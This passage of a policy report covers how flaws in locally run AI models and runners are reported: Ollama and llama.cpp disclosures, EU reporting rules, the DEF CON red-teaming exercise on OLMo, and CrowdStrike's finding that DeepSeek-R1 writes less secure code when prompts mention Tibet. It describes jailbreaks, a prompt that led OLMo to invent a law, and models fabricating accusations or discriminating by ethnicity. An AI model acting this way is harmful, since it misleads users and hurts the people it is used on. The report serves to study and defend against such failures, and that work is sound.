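Wiz also knew whom to tell, because one team maintains the official version of Ollama. Wiz could describe steps that produced the fault, and the maintainers could repeat those steps after changing the code to check that the fault was gone. Most users only needed to be told to install version 0.1.34 or newer. A model that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine is much harder to report and repair in this way.

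### When the maintainers don't answer

Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who may be busy or have lost interest. But researchers have had trouble getting answers even from Ollama, which has a company behind it.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a bug that lets an attacker stop Ollama from working. The initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software makers, reported the bug to Ollama's developers in May 2025 and asked in July whether they had received the report. It published the bug in July 2026, more than 13 months after first reporting it, and could only advise people to restrict access to the program.

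Poland's national response team had a similar experience with two bugs in Ollama's Windows updater. CERT Polska (2026) notes that the maintainers were notified early but didn't supply details or say which versions were vulnerable. The team tested versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 itself and published without knowing whether other versions had the same bugs.

The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that helps researchers reach software makers, couldn't reach Ollama. Its *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) announced a bug in April and warned that no fix was available. The bug closely resembles Cyera's, since both involve the way Ollama compresses models and expose its working memory. If they are the same, Ollama had fixed the bug two months before the announcement. Ollama could easily have clarified this, but *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx,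 2026) noted in May that nobody had established whether version 0.17.1 fixed both.

| Bug in Ollama | Private report | Fix | Public notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-37032 (Wiz) | 5 May 2024 | Released 8 May 2024 | 24 June 2024 |
| Bug that stops Ollama (Zero Day Initiative) | 28 May 2025 | None known at the public notice | 8 July 2026 |
| Two Windows updater bugs | 27 January 2026 | In the main code on 11 May 2026, release still to follow | 29 April 2026 |
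| CVE-2026-7482 (Cyera) | 2 February 2026 | Released 24 or 25 February 2026 | 1 or 4 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5757 (CERT Coordination Center) | 9 February 2026 | Unclear | 22 April 2026 |

The table covers only bugs that somebody chose to write about, and researchers have more reason to describe a frustrating case than a smooth one, so it can't show how Ollama handles reports on average. It does show that the four-hour fix in 2024 did not guarantee similar treatment for later reports.

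### Copies that stay vulnerable

Ollama's Windows program downloads and installs updates without asking the user, so the company can fix bugs in those copies remotely. The two Windows bugs were in this update mechanism. The program didn't check that an update came from Ollama, so an attacker who could tamper with the download could install malicious software instead. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates, but anyone who does so has to remember to install later fixes by hand.

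Some people get Ollama from Fedora, a version of Linux that packages the program itself, rather than from Ollama's makers. In July 2026, three months after the public notice, Sharma (2026) opened an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker asking Fedora's packagers to find out whether CVE-2026-5757 affected their copy. The entry was still open in mid-August. Fedora's users therefore had to wait for one more group to check for the bug, though the open entry doesn't prove that their copy was vulnerable.

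Copied code causes further delays. Many programs for local models contain parts of llama.cpp, and the developers of each program must notice each fix, add it to their own product and persuade users to update. On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed a serious bug in an optional part of llama.cpp that spreads a model's work across several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an attacker could crash an exposed server or run code on it. The llama.cpp project had released a fix in build b12658 two days before the disclosure.

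People who use llama.cpp directly can install that build, but people who use a desktop program based on it may not know that the program contains llama.cpp, let alone which build. The program's maker has to check whether its copy is one of the affected builds, between b11450 and b12657, and whether it includes the optional part. If the maker has abandoned the program, nobody will make these checks.

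### Reports written with AI

Jeremy Brown found CVE-2026-5757 with the help of AI, according to the CERT Coordination Center. AI tools let a researcher search far more code than before, but the maintainers still have to read each report, reproduce the fault and make sure the fix doesn't break something else. They also have to investigate reports that turn out to be wrong.

Even a few reports can create a backlog. threatroad's *Bleeding Llama* dates the report of the Windows bugs to 27 January 2026, so Ollama's maintainers received three reports covering four vulnerabilities between then and 9 February. By the end of April, they had released a confirmed fix for one of the four. AI may not have caused this backlog, since only Brown's report is known to have involved AI.

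If Brown and Cyera did find the same bug, they reported it within a week of each other. Duplicate reports take up maintainers' time, because they have to investigate both to be sure that the bug is the same. Duplicates are also a sign that an attacker with similar tools could find the bug just as easily, which makes it harder to justify leaving users uninformed for nine weeks before a bug is assigned a number.

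CVE numbers are a poor guide to how fast the total is growing, because organisations reserve them in blocks and don't necessarily use them in order. The llama.cpp bug is CVE-2026-137567, but that doesn't necessarily mean more than 137,000 others came before it that year. The Windows updater bugs and Cyera's bug became public within a week of each other, yet their numbers start at 42248 and 7482.

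### What manufacturers must report in the EU

Coordinated disclosure is largely voluntary, so Ollama was free to take 23 days to answer Cyera. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has now made a small part of the process compulsory. The Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include devices and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

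The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security. If someone broke into a runner maker's update server and put malicious code into the next version, that would almost certainly count as a severe incident.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
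| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Suppose that at nine o'clock on a Monday, a hospital shows a runner's maker that an attacker has used an unknown bug to copy patients' data. The maker has until nine on Tuesday to send the early warning, which needs little more than the names of the company and the product. By nine on Thursday it must describe the bug, the attack and anything users can do to protect themselves. If it releases a fix the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks after that.

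The manufacturer sends all this through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes it on to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. An American company would normally report in the country where its EU representative is based.

Spreading news of an unrepaired bug can be dangerous, so the national team may delay passing it on. The Commission adopted more detailed rules for these delays in December 2025, and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists them as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881. The Commission also published guidance on the whole Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this guidance as non-binding but likely to influence the authorities.

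Most of the Act's other obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These include the duty to deal with vulnerabilities during a product's support period. For 15 months, then, the Act requires manufacturers to report an exploited bug but not to fix it.

### How would the maker know?

If these rules had applied in February 2026, Ollama would probably not have had to report Bleeding Llama, because nobody had evidence of an attack. The same seems true of the November bug in llama.cpp. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) notes that that bug isn't on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

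The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. A company that hosts a model may find signs of an attack in its own logs, but the maker of a runner has to hear about it from a victim or a researcher. A victim may not notice that an attacker has copied anything. The reporting duty therefore mainly ensures that the authorities hear about attacks the maker has learned of, and does little to uncover attacks on local models.

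Voluntary reports could help more. The Act lets anyone report a vulnerability, a threat or a near miss, and ENISA planned to open its website to these reports after 11 September. A researcher who gets no answer from a maintainer could then turn to the authorities. But CERT Polska was already involved in the Windows case, and Ollama didn't give it the details either.

### Is Ollama covered?

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance treats software as a product if people download and run it themselves, but not if they only use it remotely. This is a reason to think the Act covers Ollama, which users download and run on their own machines.

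However, Ollama is open source, and the Act generally doesn't apply to freely available open-source software unless somebody markets it commercially, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. A free download can still be commercial, and Sorena, a website about compliance, gives the example of a maker that earns money from related services. Ollama's makers offer hosted models alongside the free program, so they would have a hard time arguing that it is purely a hobby. This is an interpretation, and no authority appears to have ruled on it.

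A volunteer who publishes a runner and earns nothing from it is probably outside the Act, but a company that puts the same code into a commercial desktop program is a manufacturer and has to report attacks on its own product. This is sensible for copied code, because the company is more likely than the volunteer to have customers who complain.

Open-source stewards fall between the two. They are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces their main duties. They must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but only as far as they are involved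 in developing the product. The Act exempts them from its fines.

It isn't clear whether the stewards' reporting duty has started. Sorena's *FAQ item index* dates it to 11 September 2026, the same day as for manufacturers. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the website as for manufacturers and, "once applicable", stewards, which suggests the stewards' duty starts later. A foundation that learns of an attack while this is unclear would do well to report it anyway.

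### Are weights software?

The law firm BCLP notes that the Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of "computer code". A runner clearly fits this definition. Weights are numbers that do nothing until a runner loads them, so a developer who publishes only weights could argue that they are data rather than software.

A regulator could reply that the weights determine what the system does just as much as the runner's code does, and that some model files also contain executable code. The guidance doesn't appear to settle this. The question matters less for a phone with a built-in model, because the manufacturer sells the phone, its software and the weights as one product.

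Even if the Act did cover weights, most harmful answers would fall outside its reporting duties, which concern attackers who exploit a weakness and incidents that threaten the security of data or functions. If a patient asks an ordinary question and the model recommends a dangerous dose, no attacker is involved. The e-mail about bank details wouldn't count either, because the fraudster used the model on his own laptop and didn't have to break into it.

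### The first reports

ENISA's website was accepting reports by 14 September 2026, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). No figures on the first reports seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned a runner. ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends.

Its reporting form at least includes a field for the product's name from the first day, so ENISA could count reports about Ollama or LM Studio. Reports about llama.cpp would be harder to count, because a manufacturer that has built the code into its own program will enter that program's name.

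## Flaw reports against OLMo, a model anyone can download

A company that reports a bug through ENISA's website can usually say which versions of its program have the fault and, later, which version fixes it. Nobody had a comparable routine for faults in a model's weights in 2024, so a group of researchers tried one out in public. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, they invited people to file reports against OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and offered $10,000 in prize money. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days in August, filing 200 flaw reports and earning $7,400.

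### Attacking the model card

The AI Village, the community that organised the exercise, named it Generative Red Team 2. Staff from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the company receiving reports. They also wrote a new model card with deliberately ambitious claims. According to the card, OLMo was suitable for all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a second model that filters requests and answers, would prevent harmful uses. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope described on the card.

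They needed the new card because most cards list test scores without explaining what the model is for. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) argues that a model with such a card can't be flawed under this definition, because there is no stated purpose to judge it against. If a developer has never said whether people may use a model for medical advice, a model that recommends a dangerous dose doesn't contradict anything the developer said.

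According to AI Village's *Rubric*, the panel asked of each report whether the behaviour violated the card, whether a published test already covered it, and whether the evidence was sound, including the choice and number of prompts. The panel made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most reports back after the quick checks, often because the participant had produced one bad answer of a well-known kind.

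One working attack is normally enough to justify reporting a bug like the ones in Ollama. But AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that a model that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail once in every 100 attempts on average, so anyone patient can find an example. If millions of people use the model, it will produce a huge number of bad answers, and giving each one a CVE number would be absurd.

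After half a day of judging, the panel raised the payment tenfold, to $500, for reports that justified changing the card. It also added a $50 payment for a single prompt that produced a violation. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, and the panel stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, annoyed by the rejections and the rule change, kept talking to the panel and learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

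### The winning report

A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) won the prize for the best single report. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how he asked OLMo to summarise a nonexistent Nevada law on "AI Sanitation" for a case about food trucks. OLMo gave the law a bill number and described its contents. He submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded, then wrote 12 more because the panel wanted 20.

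Ai2 responded by changing the card to say that OLMo was not meant to replace qualified professionals. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues believe this substantially reduces the risk that responsible users will repeat the known cases of lawyers submitting invented court decisions. That seems optimistic, because the change did not alter OLMo's weights, and a lawyer who had already downloaded the model would have had to go back to the card to see the change.

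### What the organisers would do differently

The organizers had planned the event in three months and joined four pieces of software to run it. While processing reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo did not always refuse. Participants did not know this, so many of their reports partly reflected how the two models were connected. Someone running OLMo at home without WildGuard would get different results.

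Judging took a lot of work because each report was a small scientific argument. Some participants made claims that didn't match their own data. Others didn't know what the panel wanted, and one participant, whose notes AI Village published, had to ask what a model card was. On the second day the panel accepted only English prompts because it had struggled to grade answers in languages like Japanese and Korean. Judging medical or legal reports required someone who knew the subject. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

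The organisers expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. But in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, which announced a third event, they conceded that developers would find it hard to use the findings at scale. They had also assumed that the tests behind the model card were accurate, and some turned out to be faulty. They therefore planned to pay people at the third event for finding errors in the tests.

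### Twelve failures in 200 prompts

Suppose a model card states that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. A tester sends 200 such requests and gets 12 harmful answers, a failure rate of 6%.

If the promise were true, the tester could expect about 4 failures. A single failure would be no evidence against the card, because a model that fails 2% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts. Twelve is different. The binomial distribution gives the probability of 12 or more failures as

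P(X ≥ 12) = Σ (from k = 12 to 200) C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200−k) ≈ 0.0008,

or about 1 in 1,270. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from roughly 3.5% to 10.2% (using Wilson's method), so even its lower end is above the promised 2%.

This is good evidence that the card is wrong, provided that the 200 prompts are a fair sample of the requests the promise covers. There are several ways they might not be:

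- The tester may have tried 600 prompts, found 12 failures and submitted only 200 prompts, including all 12. The real rate would then be 2%, exactly as promised.
- The 200 prompts may be 20 versions each of 10 questions. If all 12 failures come from one question, the tester has found one weak spot, and the calculation above, which assumes independent prompts, no longer applies.
- The developer may have measured the 98% on plain requests, while the tester used jailbreaks. Both numbers could be right.

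Selective reporting was difficult at DEF CON because participants used OLMo, Ai2's open-weight model, through the organisers' servers, which logged every prompt and answer. The organisers later released all the raw data, as AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* describes. When someone tests a model on a laptop, the only log is one the tester chooses to keep, and the developer can't verify that it is complete. But the developer has the same weights and can run its own tests. Rerunning the tester's 200 prompts would only reproduce any selective reporting, but running 200 new prompts of the same kind would expose it.

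An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group of prompts. If 9 of the failures came from 40 prompts about medicines and 3 from the other 160, the failure rate would be 22.5% for medicines and under 2% for everything else. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* recommended looking for such groups. But a tester who checks enough groups will eventually find a bad one by chance, so it's best to confirm the result with new prompts.

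Testers often use another language model to decide whether a response counts as a refusal. If that model misclassified 4% of proper refusals as harmful answers, it would add about 8 false failures to the 4 expected ones. A person should at least read the 12 responses marked as failures.

A complete report would contain the following:

| Part of the report | What the tester should supply |
| --- | --- |
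| Model | Name, version, hash of the file, and any compression |
| Set-up | Runner and its version, settings, standing instructions, filters |
| Broken promise | The exact wording on the card, and the card's date |
| Prompts | All 200, how the tester chose them, and how many others they tried |
| Judging | All 200 answers, the rule for a failure, and who applied it |
| Result | 12 failures, the confidence interval, and the rates by subject |
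| Harm | Who could get hurt, and how |
| Other copies | Any derivatives or other versions the tester checked |
| Disclosure | Who already knows, and when the tester plans to publish |

### Which copies have the flaw?

A version number can't settle this for a derivative, so a tester has to examine its behaviour.

Flaws in open-weight models can be complicated, as with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of the raw weights, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. Normally, 19% of the code the model wrote had security vulnerabilities. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike found largely the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

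CrowdStrike ran 50 coding tasks five times with each wording, so 27.2% means 68 of 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, so a few such differences are likely even without a flaw. But the wordings it singles out, about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, share an obvious theme, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

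Other copies of R1 have behaved differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed clearly from those of other companies' models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), researchers have also edited or compressed R1 so that it no longer refuses to answer political questions. These findings don't establish whether the coding flaw disappears too.

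A derivative can also have faults that its parent lacks. Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant further training can bring out harmful behaviour. A report about the parent is therefore a reason to test a derivative, not a substitute for testing it. CrowdStrike's post doesn't mention a report to DeepSeek or a repaired version. In it, CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model thoroughly where they intend to use it.

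### One report for everyone affected

A tester who wants to report such a flaw to everyone who should know has to fill in many forms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form, legal protection for testers, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected party. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built a version of the form and the shared system, after surveying 12 existing channels and consulting 49 experts (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

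The number of required fields in those channels ranged from 4 on one of OpenAI's forms to as many as 20 at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and recipients rarely passed a report on to a competitor whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and shows further questions only where they are relevant. The tester can download the finished report or have it sent to selected developers, databases and security agencies. Statistics are optional, which makes reporting easier, but the developer may receive the kind of single example that the DEF CON panel kept sending back.

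Routing reports to the right people is the harder part for local models. FLARE-AI, which Hugging Face helped build, can automatically select the developer when a report names a model. But someone would still have to find the models derived from it and contact their developers. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through further training, which they leave to future work. They also haven't yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

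### Protection for testers

People who look for flaws in a model often have to break the developer's rules, for example by asking for malware to see whether the model refuses. A safe harbour is a commitment not to punish them for this if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Security researchers spent decades winning such protection. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues want the same protection for independent testing of language models, even when a developer has no reporting programme.

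Testers of hosted models most need protection from the developer, which can close their accounts. Someone who tests an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to lose and doesn't access anyone else's machine. But the licence may still prohibit certain uses, and the developer could object to the published results, so an explicit promise not to take legal action would help these testers too.

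Developers cannot promise testers immunity from criminal law. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, the tester may commit an offence by keeping the evidence. FLARE-AI therefore blocks reports involving this material and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 channels in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such cases.

Testers also have to decide when to publish. Waiting for a fix makes less sense than it did for the Ollama bugs, because releasing a better model won't fix the copies already downloaded. A sensible compromise would be to publish the failure rate and the affected uses early, so that people can avoid those uses, and to hold back prompts that would mainly help attackers.

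### The AI Vulnerability Database

Once a report is public, other people need to be able to find it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit, collects reproducible failures of specific models, whereas the AI Incident Database collects harmful events. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced a relaunch with 277 new reports and explicitly included open-weight models.

AVID distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure (AVID's *Database*). For now it adds only reports, because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

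One record concerns gpt-oss-20b, the model that PromptLock used. An automated scanner tested whether the model would repeat text used in attacks on databases, and the model passed 8 of 10 attempts, according to AVID (2026). With only ten attempts, the true failure rate could be from about 6% to 51%. The record lists Together AI, a hosting company, as the deployer, so a copy on a laptop with different settings might do better or worse. The record is a useful lead for someone choosing a model, but a report like it would have earned little at DEF CON.

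### What open-weight developers accept

Two of the developers in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI and Google, publish open-weight models. Both accept reports about their own systems and handle security problems separately from bad content. Google's bug bounty programme covers three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for content. The survey doesn't establish whether either company would treat a report about a downloaded copy differently. It includes no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Z.AI.

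OpenAI has also paid for reports of flaws in an open-weight model. When it released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it launched a public challenge with a $500,000 prize fund, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That was 50 times the amount offered for OLMo. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). But OpenAI published the weights when the challenge began, so the participants' findings could improve only later releases.

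### False accusations from Gemma

In autumn 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma made up a story and linked to news articles that didn't exist. Blackburn reported this in a letter to Google's chief executive, a channel that isn't open to most people.

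Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available to them through an API, according to Android Authority. eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* quotes the company's explanation that "we never intended this to be a consumer tool". Ai2 had responded similarly to OLMo's legal advice, saying the model was not intended for that use.

Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) describes a second letter, in which she objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though this figure probably counts downloads, not people. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. She gave no failure rate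 for either model, so her letters wouldn't have met the DEF CON standard, but a false accusation of rape is serious even if it appears only once.

Robby Starbuck, an activist whom Gemma had also linked to invented allegations, sued Google in October 2025. He says he had been complaining about its AI products since December 2023, first in public posts and later in letters to its legal department. A Google employee contacted him on the day of his first post. According to his lawsuit, she wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned.

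On 24 July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. In the opinion, Adams (2026), the judge accepts Starbuck's allegations only for the purpose of that decision. The judge also mostly refers to Bard, Gemini and Gemma together as "Google AI", so the opinion doesn't settle which statements came from Gemma. Google may eventually have to pay damages, but neither Google nor the court has a practical way to correct the copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded.

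## What the EU AI Act asks of a deployer who runs a model locally

Blackburn and Starbuck took their complaints about Gemma to Google, which had trained the model. The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that sell or use a system built around a model. These companies may be much closer to the harm than the developer is, and if they run the model on their own server, they may hold the only record of what it did.

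Suppose a logistics company in the Netherlands receives thousands of applications for warehouse jobs. In January 2028, it starts using an open-weight model on its own server to read the CVs and reject the weaker half. On Monday 6 March, a personnel manager discovers that the model has rejected candidates by ethnicity. (The story takes place in 2028 because the rules it depends on don't apply yet.)

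### Provider or deployer?

Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

If the company bought the screening system, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. Running the system on its own server doesn't change that.

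A company that downloads a model's weights and writes its own screening program is both the provider and the deployer of that system. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company can put a system into service by building it for its own use, even if it never sells it.

The company could also become a provider by accident, without writing any code. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if the company buys a general office assistant and somebody in personnel starts using it to rank applicants.

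In all of these versions, the developer of the open-weight model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, not the provider of the screening system, and the two roles have separate duties.

The Act's reporting duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including filtering job applications. The duties also apply to high-risk systems released under an open-source licence, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover them.

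### How the company could find out

Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists competent human oversight, control of the input data and telling people that they are subject to AI-assisted decisions. But a manager who reads rejected CVs one at a time may see a plausible reason for each rejection. Finding discrimination requires comparing groups of candidates, and most CVs don't state ethnicity.

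Data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, lets deployers use such data to look for bias, but only in exceptional cases and only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The company should therefore try invented CVs first.

It could write 200 and make two copies of each, one with a typically Dutch name and one with a typically Moroccan name. Suppose the model accepts 90 of the first set and 62 of the second:

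| Model's decision on the two copies | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts both | 56 |
| Accepts only the copy with the Dutch name | 34 |
| Accepts only the copy with the Moroccan name | 6 |
| Rejects both | 104 |

If the names made no difference, the 40 pairs with different decisions should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. This is strong evidence that the model responds to the names. It may also respond to schools or languages, which this test keeps the same in both copies.

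Because the company runs the model locally, it has the exact file used to make the decisions and can repeat the test as often as it likes, whereas a hosted model may have changed since January.

The new rule on sensitive data permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems have a stronger duty to examine their data for bias, but a vendor who builds on someone else's open-weight model may know very little about how that model was trained. Few models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

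### Six months of logs

The test shows that the model discriminates, but the company needs its logs to identify the people the model has rejected. Article 26(6), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. Logs from a local system normally are, because they are on the company's own disk.

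Providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically. Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so a company that builds a screening program around it has to add logging itself. The Act leaves the content of most logs fairly open, so a log might show that the model rejected application 812 at 10:14, but not the CV or the model's reasons.

Keeping the logs for six months is enough in this case, since the company discovers the problem after two. If it had taken until December, it could lawfully have deleted the logs from January to May, and some of the rejected candidates might never learn what happened. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most medium-sized companies have rules for keeping records but often can't show that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

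### When discrimination is a serious incident

Companies have to report only serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

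The third category covers discrimination by ethnicity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, limits it to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, so the logistics company can have little doubt that its case qualifies. A bakery that rejected three of its twelve applicants this way might argue that the scale was too small. But the Act's own definition of this category doesn't mention scale, and a court could well disagree with the Commission.

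The company also isn't excused if the model only made a first selection. The draft treats harm as indirect when an employer considers only the applications that have passed an AI check.

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost two months late and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to be public. The draft has empty brackets where further examples should go, so the details below may change.

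### From discovery to report

Article 26(5), which Blue Note Logic quotes, requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check whether products comply with the law). In the draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft treats a provider who hasn't answered within 24 hours as unreachable. For a company that bought its system and discovered the problem at nine o'clock on Monday, the latest dates would be as follows:

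| Date in March 2028 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday 6, 9:00 | The company discovers the discrimination |
| Tuesday 7, 9:00 | It has told the vendor and the authority |
| Wednesday 8, 9:00 | The vendor hasn't answered, so the company takes over its duties |
| Tuesday 21 | The company has sent the full report, or an incomplete one to be followed by the rest |
| Tuesday 28 | The authority has taken appropriate measures |

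The company has at most 15 days, until 21 March, to report. The report is due as soon as the company has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the harm. After the test with the 200 CVs, the company would have trouble justifying another two weeks' wait.

The 24-hour rule is harsh on deployers. If the company wrote to a small vendor on a Friday afternoon, it could be responsible for the vendor's duties by Saturday afternoon. But the rule is useful for local systems whose makers are hard to find. If the company had downloaded a free screening program from someone known only by a username, that person could be the provider, and the authority would get a report even if they never replied.

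Two other deadlines apply in more urgent cases. If a person dies, the report is due within 10 days. This could happen if a fire service used a local model to rank emergency calls and the model ranked a heart attack last. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a model wrecking equipment in a power station.

The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. If the Dutch company had also screened applicants in Belgium and Germany, its case might qualify. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, so it isn't clear that discrimination in hiring counts. The company would do well to report within two days anyway, since the first report can be incomplete.

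### If the company built the system itself

A company that is both provider and deployer has no separate provider to notify. Read literally, Article 73 might not require it to file the provider's report either. The article requires reports from providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", and a company that builds a system for its own use hasn't placed it on the market.

Legislators probably didn't intend this literal reading. Another paragraph of the same article mentions systems that providers have placed on the market or put into service, and the European Commission summarises the duty in its draft guidance without mentioning the market. Even under the literal reading, the company is a deployer and must tell the authority. It could mainly argue about the formal report and the investigation that follows. The Commission should settle this in the final guidance, because building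 a private system around downloaded weights is an obvious way to use an open-weight model.

### Keeping the evidence and correcting the model

After reporting, the provider, or a deployer who has taken over its duties, must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must not, without first telling the authorities, change the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples of such changes.

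The company should therefore stop using the system, then copy the weights, settings, prompts and logs before anyone tries to repair it. The company should also check whether the runner updates itself, as Ollama's Windows program does, because an automatic update could change how the model answers and might prevent an investigator from reproducing the rejections.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It must also notify the Commission and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority. The report would therefore reach people who can act on it, and the company can correct its own copy of the model, or at least switch it off and have someone reread the CVs.

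A vendor that sold the system can send a repaired version to its other customers. But if the company built the system itself, other employers may have built similar ones around the same open-weight model, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn them. Under its heading for the Commission's own role, the draft has only a note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System". An alert that named the model and gave its hash would be well worth adding.

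### Why none of this applies yet

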